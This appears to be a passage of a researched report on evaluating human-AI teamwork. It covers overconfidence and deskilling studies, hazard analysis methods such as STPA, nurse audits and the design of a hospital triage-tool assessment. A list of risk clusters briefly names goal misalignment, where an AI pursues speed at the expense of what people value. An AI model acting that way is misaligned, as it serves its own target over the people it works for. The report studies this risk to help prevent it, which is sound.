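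Other teams began by agreeing who knew what and who had to approve certain actions. With these rules, the three-member team scored 0.76. Sharing the initiative more evenly was not enough by itself to raise the score. When the agent and the simulated researcher agreed only on roles and a plan, without the approvals, evenness rose from 0.37 to 0.69 but the score fell from 0.68 to 0.64. The scores had standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

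All the participants ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, so the simulated colleagues may have known little that the agent didn't. A real archaeologist would probably contribute more. The approval rule is worth testing with real teams, but a busy person might delay the work or approve an action without reading it, and the simulation was not designed to measure either problem.

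## Effects on confidence, judgement and skill

A person who approves an AI agent's work has to know enough to judge it, and working with AI may change what people know. Suppose a hospital tests its nurses with the early-warning score switched on, repeats the test a year later and gets the same good result. The nurses may still have become more confident in their assessments but no more accurate. They may no longer admit doubt or call a doctor. On a night when the system is down, they may miss signs they would have noticed a year earlier.

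Misplaced confidence and unwillingness to admit doubt affect decisions while the AI is in use, but lost skill becomes visible only when the AI is unavailable. A nurse could have any one of these problems without the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Confidence and accuracy

A person's confidence is calibrated if they are right as often as they expect to be, for example on 80% of the answers they feel 80% sure about. To measure this, an evaluator asks people after each case how likely they are to be right, then groups answers given with similar confidence:

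overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between the group's confidence and its accuracy)

Suppose a nurse makes 100 assessments. She is 90% sure of 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. She is 60% sure of the other 40 and gets 32 right, which is 80%. Her average confidence is 78% and her accuracy is 74%, so she is overconfident by four points. But her calibration error is 20 points, because her confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second. She is also more accurate when she feels less sure, so her confidence would lead her to double-check the assessments that are more often right.

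People use their confidence to decide when to get help. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people's self-confidence may affect their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does. UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that wording that conveys uncertainty helps them judge it better.

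### Willingness to say "I don't know"

An evaluator can measure how readily people admit doubt by letting them decline to answer and counting how often they do. Declining more often isn't always better. If declining costs nothing and gains nothing, a person should answer when

chance of being right > cost of a wrong answer ÷ (value of a right answer + cost of a wrong answer)

The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 90% when the harm is nine times the good.

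*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on how access to AI affects whether people decline to answer a question. Participants were asked six questions about films and could decline any of them. Some had no AI. Others could request an answer from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

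| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
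| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

News coverage in July 2026, such as *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), reported that AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different groups of people. The "I don't know" figures are from the second experiment, which had the largest drop in such answers. The accuracy figures pool participants who were not paid for accuracy, and the confidence figures are from the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence. Still, "I don't know" answers fell sharply in every experiment.

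In the third experiment, unpaid participants without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI reported 75.9 and got 10% right. If we treat the confidence scores as percentages, a rough estimate of overconfidence is two percentage points without AI and 66 with it.

Accuracy dropped largely because the researchers chose questions they expected the AI to get wrong. They asked about small visual details that people rarely write about online, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost every time, and from the second experiment onwards the researchers showed participants its recorded wrong answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants might have become more accurate with one of those models.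 The experiments therefore can't show how AI affects accuracy in general, and the researchers did not intend them to.

The drop in "I don't know" answers could occur more widely, because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. The researchers argue that sensible delegation can't explain the drop, since the advice was usually wrong, but a participant whose chatbot is normally right about films might reasonably have expected it to be right again. Unpaid participants also lost nothing by guessing. And because the researchers counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know", some of the drop may have come from participants who found it easier to copy an answer than to think of one.

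The paid groups provide stronger evidence, because a wrong answer cost them money. In the fifth experiment, paid participants with AI answered 93% of the questions and lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, while those without AI lost less than one cent. The share of right answers also fell with AI, so some people must have given up answers that they would have got right, rather than only using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

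Payment made participants somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, they asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy and 5.3 when they weren't. They also got more questions right when paid. This gives some support to a theory by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues that time pressure pushes managers to accept AI answers and that being accountable for a decision pushes them to think it through (described in Dunham, 2026, *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*). But with small payments, participants still answered "I don't know" far less often than without AI.

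Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be limited to films, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it is as large when the AI is usually right. Fewer "I don't know" answers might be an improvement if the AI is usually right. A hospital could find out by giving nurses some cases its AI gets right, some it gets wrong and some that nobody could settle from the available data, then counting how often the nurses ask for help with each kind.

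Skilled workers may also set aside their own good judgement. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an assistant for customer-service agents at Alibaba. With the assistant, the agents who had been weakest before the trial received higher customer ratings. Agents in the top fifth received lower ratings, and their customers were more likely to come back with the same problem. These top agents may have replaced their own good answers with worse ones from the AI. The trial does not show that they lost any skill, because it measured their work while they had the assistant.

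### Testing skill without AI

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that someone once had. A beginner who uses AI from the start may instead fail to acquire the ability at all. Both require tests without AI. To measure deskilling, an evaluator tests people before they start using AI and again later, and does the same with similar people who never use it:

effect of AI = (later score − earlier score, AI users) − (later score − earlier score, non-users)

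If AI users' average score on a skill test falls from 28 to 22 while non-users' falls from 28 to 24, AI accounts for two of the six points its users lost. Beginners may have no earlier skill to test, so the evaluator randomly assigns some to learn with AI and others to learn without it.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use show what people produce but not whether they could produce it alone, and proposes linking them to independent tests. Such tests already exist for competitive programmers. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a practice site where people can use AI, and linked them to the entrants of two contests that ban it and supervise contestants in person. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in skill, because one practises with its help and the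 other lets it replace practice. The results were consistent with the supervised contests selecting people who had acquired the skill.

Supervision matters in tests of skill because some participants use AI when they are not supposed to. In online pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked participants' screen recordings. An unsupervised test could easily miss a loss of skill, because the people with the least skill have the most reason to use AI.

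### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose skills. The best-known evidence on such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

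*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

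The study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas whether or not AI had changed their skills. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain.

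Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, including one where it dropped from 39.7% to about 28%. Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean could explain the large drops, since rates that are unusually high partly by luck tend to fall afterwards.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had AI, although this difference could be due to chance. By contrast, a review of 44 trials, cited by Zhou, found that AI raises detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The later patients in Poland may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have become less careful even when the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may also have made doctors in earlier trials worse at working without it, which would mean that those trials exaggerated its benefit.

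Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. A doctor with 28 years' experience seems unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI. An evaluator could test this by removing the AI for several weeks and seeing how quickly detection recovers.

Better evidence of forgetting comes from a much longer period of use. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

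### Learning with AI

Experiments with beginners can assign AI at random, which avoids most of the problems of before-and-after studies. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 developers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. On a later quiz without AI, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Lenharo. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing it questions.

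Making mistakes may have helped developers learn. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Twelve developers increasingly let it write the code or repeatedly asked it to find and fix problems, and these groups averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked it to explain its code or asked only about concepts, and these groups averaged between 65% and 86%, although the 86% came from two people. Most of these twelve therefore learned about as much as people without AI, not more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions.

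The experiment lasted about an hour. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a fixed fee, so participants had little reason to learn the Trio library. Someone who needed it for their job might have taken more care.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a larger trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guided tutor based on the same model. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind the widely quoted percentages:

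| How students practised | Practice score out of 100 | Change | Exam score out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | – | 32 | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | +48% | 27 | −17% |
| Guided tutor | 65 | +127% | 32 | no significant change |

The 17% loss is about five points out of 100, and it reflects a failure to learn rather than a loss of earlier skill. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasted.

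Bastani and colleagues think the main problem with the ordinary chatbot was that students used it as a "crutch". Their most common message to it was a request for the answer. The chatbot's errors could also have taught students mistakes, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. But students with the chatbot did not do significantly worse on exam questions that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was most often wrong.

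The guided tutor had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem, and was told to give hints without revealing the answer. It seems to have prevented the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had used books. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) reported more encouraging results in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. They gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, though the difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors could have been due to chance.

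Students misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse on the exam, and those who used the guided tutor thought they had done better. The developers judged their learning more accurately. Those who used AI reported learning less, and some regretted not paying more attention to the code. A school or company therefore can't rely on a survey to reveal that people are learning less with AI.

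### Workers who kept what they learned

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) provides the main evidence that working with AI can build skill. The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more.

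The assistant sometimes broke down without warning. During these outages, agents who had used it were still more productive than they had been before it was introduced. Some of that improvement could have come from ordinary experience on the job, but NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that they also outperformed agents who had never used the assistant. Because nobody chose when the outages happened, they are a fairer test than days when agents decided to work without AI.

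Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely kept the largest gains, while the developers and students who relied on AI most seem to have learned least. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that an agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use that on the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. The tasks also differ, since a good reply to a common complaint can be reused almost unchanged, but an exam requires students to solve a new problem. Agents who were keen to improve may also have both followed the AI more and learned more. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so a company whose work is more like problem-solving than customer support shouldn't assume that its staff will learn as the agents did.

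### When losing a skill matters

People have always given up some skills when a machine could replace them, often with little harm. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a developer can easily correct a mistake in syntax by asking an AI or searching the web. How much a loss matters depends on how often people still need the skill. If AI improves results by g points when it is on and makes people d points worse when it is off, and a is the share of cases with AI, then

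average change = a × g − (1 − a) × d

In colonoscopy, g might be eight points, the gain in the trials that Zhou cites, and d might be six, the drop in Poland. Detection would then improve overall if the AI was on for more than 43% of examinations. But if the doctors' unaided detection in those trials had already fallen by six points, the gain over their original level would be only two points. The AI would then have to be on for more than 75% of examinations, so a clinic that used it on alternate days would have lower detection overall.

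If a hospital's AI worked on all but one day of the year, the annual figures would barely show that staff could no longer manage without it. The hospital would notice only on the day the AI stopped. According to Bastani and colleagues, similar over-reliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots minimise their use of it, so that they could fly safely when it failed.

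Supervisors need skill even when the AI never stops working, because they have to notice its mistakes. The developers who had used AI did worst on questions about finding errors, a skill needed to check an AI's code. A supervisor may not need every skill the task once required. They could probably review a program without remembering the exact names of Trio's functions, as long as they understood how the program's parts should work together.

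Training novices is harder, since they have no earlier skill to recover. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software, where AI takes over the routine fixes that junior developers used to learn from, but companies still need senior developers to design systems and check the AI's code. It reports that employment of US developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms has grown. AI may not be the only cause. A company can also save money by hiring fewer juniors and leave its competitors to train the senior staff it will need later.

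The Polish doctors each did thousands of colonoscopies, mostly before they had AI, but a trainee who starts now may do very few without it. A before-and-after study could not detect what that trainee failed to learn, because the trainee would have no earlier period of working without AI to compare against. A hospital would have to compare trainees who regularly practise without AI with trainees who don't, and follow both groups until they are supervising the AI themselves.

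## Tracing hazards through workflows and organisations

A nurse who knows when to doubt an AI can still miss an emergency if she has too many alerts to check, or if everyone on the ward thinks someone else is responding. Experiments on single decisions rarely reveal such problems, because participants usually judge one case at a time with no other work waiting. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) similarly criticises standard models of how people work with machines for assuming one person, one machine and a narrow task. In an emergency, several teams may have to coordinate under time pressure, with incomplete information and changing goals.

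Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 20 of them deteriorate on a given day. An early-warning system flags 90% of those 20 and 10% of the rest, so staff get 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, they spend more than 19 hours a day on alerts, 16 of them on false alarms. In an experiment where half the patients deteriorated, 90% of the same system's alerts would be correct, compared with 16% in the hospital. Hospital staff might well start ignoring alerts, a problem known as alarm fatigue, but participants in the experiment would have little reason to.

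Staffing can make this worse. If a manager expects the system to save time and removes a nurse from each shift, the remaining nurses have less time for each alert, even though the system is as accurate as before. Unclear responsibility is another hazard that an experiment with one participant can't detect. If an alert goes to both a nurse and a doctor, each may leave it to the other.

### System-theoretic process analysis

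System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before they cause an accident. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook. Older methods trace accidents to a chain of broken parts and human errors. According to the handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". The patient with slurred speech and a low score fits this, because the sensors and the score both worked as designed.

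Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a system under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. An alert prompts a clinician to consider diagnostic tests, and the clinician makes the decision.

The analysis starts with the losses that people want to avoid. Rismani and colleagues listed a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and loss of patient privacy. Analysts then identify hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. For example, a clinician might misdiagnose a baby.

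Next, analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller gets. For example, a data team controls the dataset and a clinician controls treatment. The alert's place in the diagram depends on hospital policy. It is feedback if clinicians are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the AI is in effect a controller, even if everyone calls it decision support. The sepsis alert that led to an order for fluids in Adam Hart's account functioned as a controller in this sense.

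Analysts then look for ways each action could be unsafe. The examples below apply the standard questions to a clinician's response to a sepsis alert.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The baby has sepsis but no alert appears, so nobody orders a test |
| Taken when not needed | A false alarm leads to a needless blood test |
| Taken too early or too late | The alert appears during a shift change and the test is hours late |
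| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Staff end close monitoring when the score falls, but the baby is still ill |

Finally, analysts look for causes. Rismani and colleagues found that a clinician who didn't understand the reason for an alarm might order the wrong test, and that the data team might have given the model misleading clinical variables. The late test in the table could have a simpler cause, such as one nurse covering two rooms. Each cause suggests a safety requirement, such as sending any alert that goes unanswered for ten minutes to a second, named clinician. Analysts can also use experimental results to identify causes. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists automation bias and misleading explanations as possible causes.

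Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could miss the danger that a clinician will trust or misread an imperfect alert. But STPA depends on the analysts' knowledge of the work. For the sepsis system, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the developer and data scientist, then checked the hazards against other research and with experts. Nurses on the unit might have described a different workflow. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. They also acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback poorly represents colleagues who make a decision together.

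### The five-step analysis

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method that starts with the work instead of the harm:

1. Draw a diagram of who does and decides what, with a separate lane for each person or system.
2. Mark every point where something passes between a person and the AI.
3. Go through a general list of ways in which each exchange could fail.
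4. Rewrite those failures to fit the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list includes questions about whether the AI's output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same result, and whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. It also covers how the AI deals with uncertainty and with cases near the limits of what it was designed for. Separate questions cover how people might use the output as intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

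Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They based the scenario on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft had a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. If the AI's recommendation is too hard to understand in the time available, the controller may follow it blindly or learn to ignore the AI altogether.

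For the sepsis system, the diagram would have one lane for the AI, which calculates a risk from the baby's data, and another for the clinician, who sees the alert, examines the baby and decides whether to order a test. Suppose the alert appears whenever the risk is above 50%. A baby whose risk hovers around 50% could set it off repeatedly. Analysts might trace these repeated alerts forward to clinicians starting to dismiss alerts, and would trace them back to the single threshold. Developers could make the alert appear at 50% and clear only below 40%, but analysts should trace the effects of that change as well, because some alerts would stay on longer than necessary.

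An analyst using STPA might overlook a flickering alert, and one using the five-step analysis could easily miss an understaffed night shift. Larwood and colleagues deliberately leave general human factors and system safety to other methods. They also concentrate on steps two to four and offer no fixed procedure for tracing hazards. Neither they nor Rismani and colleagues compared the hazards they found with later incidents, so it is unclear what share of real hazards either method would identify.

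### Adding socio-technical alignment to the risk equation

A list of hazards doesn't show which ones matter most. Engineers often describe risk as a set of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, fᵢ is its likelihood and cᵢ is the harm it could cause. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, worry that people who use this equation concentrate on equipment and neglect how it interacts with staff and the organisation. They add a variable for socio-technical alignment, STA:

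R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

The technical part covers how clearly the AI or its developers communicate its task and limits. The human part covers operators' competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational part covers safety culture and training. STA is above 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means the parts fit together well and reduce risk, and a value above 1 means a poor fit increases it.

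Flehmig and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system for refuelling (bunkering) with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. A second design adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the usual equation, these additions should reduce risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that they could also confuse operators, require more training and conflict with existing procedures, which might cancel the benefit. They don't calculate STA for either design.

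The additions could make the design less safe, even if the AI misses fewer leaks, by causing operators to act on a smaller share of its warnings. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the basic design the AI misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous leaks, and operators fail to act on 5% of the other 900. The emergency shutdown then has to deal with 100 + 45 = 145 leaks. Suppose the additions halve the AI's misses to 50. If operators still fail to act on 5% of warnings, the shutdown has to deal with about 98 leaks. But if the extra displays raise the operators' failure rate above 10%, it has to deal with more than the 145 leaks in the basic design.

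This calculation uses only the ordinary equation. Engineers could measure the operators' failure rate by testing both designs in a simulator. To reach the same break-even point with the new variable, they would have to raise STA from 1 to about 1.5, with no way to check that figure. Flehmig and colleagues don't specify the function f or the weight of each part, and they say the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". If the likelihoods already include operators' mistakes, multiplying by STA would count those mistakes twice.

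The upper limit of 2 also seems arbitrary. In the British breast-screening study, the AI's prompts slightly more than doubled readers' miss rate on cancers that the AI had missed. That is one kind of error, not the total risk, but it gives little reason to think that a poor fit can at most double risk.

An evaluator can measure parts of STA by testing what operators know, timing their responses and counting how many have completed training. Safety culture is harder to measure, and combining everything into one number is currently a matter of judgement. To validate that number, researchers would have to score many sites and show that the scores predict later accidents or near misses better than the usual risk estimate does. Flehmig and colleagues accept that their example is not a formal validation and that the usual equation can already include these factors. They argue that a separate variable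 makes people less likely to forget the factors, but a checklist could do the same without implying false precision.

### Six clusters of risk

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, take a broader view. They divide collaboration into four stages: allocating tasks, interacting with the AI, getting feedback and adopting it over the long term. Across these stages they identify six clusters of risk:

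- trust miscalibration, or relying on the AI too much or too little
- cognitive burden, including the work of checking outputs and responding to alerts
- an accountability gap, where nobody is sure who is responsible
- capability erosion, which includes deskilling
- goal misalignment, where the AI pursues something like speed at the expense of what people value
- AI anxiety and technostress, including fear of losing one's job

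A problem at one stage can cause another later. For example, if a hospital allocates tasks without deciding who answers alerts, nurses may have to decide during an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues cite papers on every cluster of risks in fields from journalism to defence, but this shows only that researchers discuss these risks, not how common they are. They also propose that the clusters trigger one another, but acknowledge that the strength and direction of these links are largely untested. Experiments support some links better than others.

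| Proposed link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Heavy workload makes people trust AI too much | Plausible, but the experiments by Bansal, Kim and Morey did not vary workload |
| Long explanations tire people, who then accept bad advice | Explanations often increase acceptance of wrong answers, but those experiments did not show that tiredness was the reason |
| Relying on AI erodes skill | Trials found that beginners can learn less with AI, but customer-support agents kept what they had learned |
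| Unclear responsibility makes people give up control | Indirect: judges became more lenient when a recommendation supported it, perhaps because they expected less blame |
| Losing skill reduces confidence and causes anxiety | Conjecture; in the film-question experiment, people with AI were less accurate but more confident |
| Stress makes people delegate more, which makes them more dependent | Conjecture; Ahmed and colleagues call for research on it |

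The links matter because fixing one problem can worsen another. Ahmed and colleagues note that making people think harder before they accept AI advice can add to their workload and frustration. An evaluator could test the first link in the table by randomly assigning nurses either five or ten simulated patients and comparing how often each group accepts a wrong score.

### Whether nurses follow the procedure

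A hospital's written procedure may say that a nurse checks every alert, but an evaluator needs to know whether nurses do. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, studied 87 nurses responsible for responding to alerts at a large Romanian hospital. Auditors looked at ten alerts per nurse and checked whether the nurse had:

- recorded a human check of the AI's output before acting on it
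- noted which AI tool and version they had used
- told the patient about the AI's role, where the procedure required it
- reported any output that looked wrong
- avoided sending identifiable patient data to unapproved AI tools

Only 44 of the 87 nurses met every applicable requirement for all ten alerts. This is a strict standard, and nurses handled 76% of individual alerts correctly. If every nurse had been equally likely to lapse, only about 6% would have handled all ten correctly, so the lapses were concentrated among certain nurses. Tănase and colleagues found little difference between wards, but all the wards had the same alert system and procedure, so comparing them could not reveal a hospital-wide problem.

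Among nurses trained in AI rules and data protection, 70% met the standard, compared with 36% of the others. The training may not have caused the whole difference, because trained nurses also tended to have higher qualifications. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Nurses who scored higher on a test of the relevant rules were much more likely to meet the standard, but the test covered some of the same duties as the audit.

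Neither workload nor the number of alerts was significantly associated with following the procedure. This is some evidence against blaming overwork, but the study was small and compared nurses' overall workloads, so it can't show whether a given nurse skipped steps during the busiest hours.

The audit also measured recorded care, which can differ from the care patients received. A nurse might examine a patient and forget to record it, or tick the box without looking. The reporting failures are more worrying. Of the 61 nurses who saw at least one alert that looked wrong, only 38 reported every such alert. An STPA diagram would show this as a missing feedback loop, because the people who could correct the system don't hear about its mistakes.

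### UK guidance on hidden risks

Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) gives UK organisations a way to look for such problems before they introduce an AI tool. The toolkit came from the team that had developed Assist, a generative AI tool for government communicators. The toolkit sorts hidden risks into six categories: quality assurance, using a tool for the wrong task, emotions and perceptions, workflow and organisation, ethics, and loss of human connection or over-reliance on technology.

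The toolkit illustrates these with invented scenarios. In one, a manager cuts staff because they expect AI to save time, and the overstretched team is afraid to object. In another, an analyst with an urgent deadline copies AI output into a briefing without checking it against official sources, and colleagues repeat its errors. For Assist, the team listed more than 100 possible risks and narrowed them to 33 by judging how likely and severe each was. The toolkit doesn't report how many of these risks occurred or how much harm the precautions prevented, so it is better evidence of how to organise the work than of whether it succeeds.

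Government Communications also warns against relying on human oversight alone. It says, for example, that 90% of overrides in studies of bail judges increased bias. If this refers to the study by Angelova and colleagues, it misreads their finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the general warning still stands. According to the toolkit, people who oversee an AI need the expertise to judge its output, enough time to review it and the authority to challenge it.

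A hospital can use simple arithmetic to check whether staff have enough time to review alerts. In the example of 1,000 patients, properly checking 116 alerts a day at ten minutes each takes more than 19 hours of staff time. If the rota provides only eight hours, staff have about four minutes for each alert, however well trained they are.

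## Designing an assessment and deciding whether to deploy

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI triage tool that flags ward patients who may be deteriorating. The supplier says the tool flags 90% of emergencies and 10% of other patients. The hospital needs to know what will happen when its own nurses use it. The hospital can find out in stages, with a simulated test, then a silent run on live patients, then a trial on some wards. A bad tool would probably fail one of these stages before it affected many people.

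### The decision, its losses and the baselines

Evaluators can test whether nurses correctly decide when to call the emergency team, because they can check each decision against what happened to the patient. Whether the tool "helps nurses" is too vague to test. The main errors are missed emergencies and needless calls, which take the team away from other patients. Before anyone sees the results, staff and patients should agree how many needless calls are as bad as one missed emergency. Otherwise the hospital could pick a ratio that favours a tool it already wants.

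The evaluators need three baselines: nurses without any score, the tool alone (so that every flag triggers a call), and current practice. The first and last differ if the ward already uses a points score such as NEWS2. The comparison with current practice matters most for deciding whether to buy the tool, while the comparison with the tool alone shows what the nurses contribute.

### Choosing the cases

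As in joint activity testing, the evaluators should include extra emergencies and extra tool errors. They should then weight the results by how common each kind of patient is on the wards. Here are some invented results for a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate:

| Kind of patient | Number per 1,000 | Nurse calls, current practice | Nurse calls, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, flagged | 18 | 70% | 95% |
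| Emergency, not flagged | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Stable, flagged | 98 | 5% | 20% |
| Stable, not flagged | 882 | 2% | 1% |

missed emergencies, current practice = 18 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.20 = 5.8 per 1,000

missed emergencies, with tool = 18 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.60 = 2.1 per 1,000

The same calculation gives 22.5 needless calls under current practice and 28.4 with the tool. Without the weighting, the tool would have looked harmful, because half the emergencies in the test were ones it missed.

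Old records are a convenient source of test cases, but they leave out anything nobody wrote down. A nurse can't notice slurred speech in a table of vital signs, so a test built only from records underestimates what nurses can do unaided. Some cases should use video or actors.

### How many nurses and how many patients

The participants should be the people who will use the tool, including night staff, agency staff and new graduates. The evaluators also need enough patients, because a tool that helps with one patient may do harm with another. If N nurses all judge the same K patients, the uncertainty in the tool's average effect is roughly

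standard error² = a² ÷ N + b² ÷ K + c² ÷ (N × K)

where a is how much the effect varies between nurses, b is how much it varies between patients, and c is the remaining variation. Suppose these are 10, 20 and 40 percentage points. With 400 nurses and 10 patients, the margin of error is about 12.5 points either way. With 40 nurses and 100 patients, it is about 5 points, although the number of judgements is still 4,000. Recruiting unlimited nurses for the ten-patient test would barely help, because the second term would stay the same. The experiment with 462 nursing students and nurses had this weakness, since it used only ten patients.

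Each nurse should judge some patients with the tool and others without it, assigned at random, so that no nurse judges the same patient twice.

### What participants need to know

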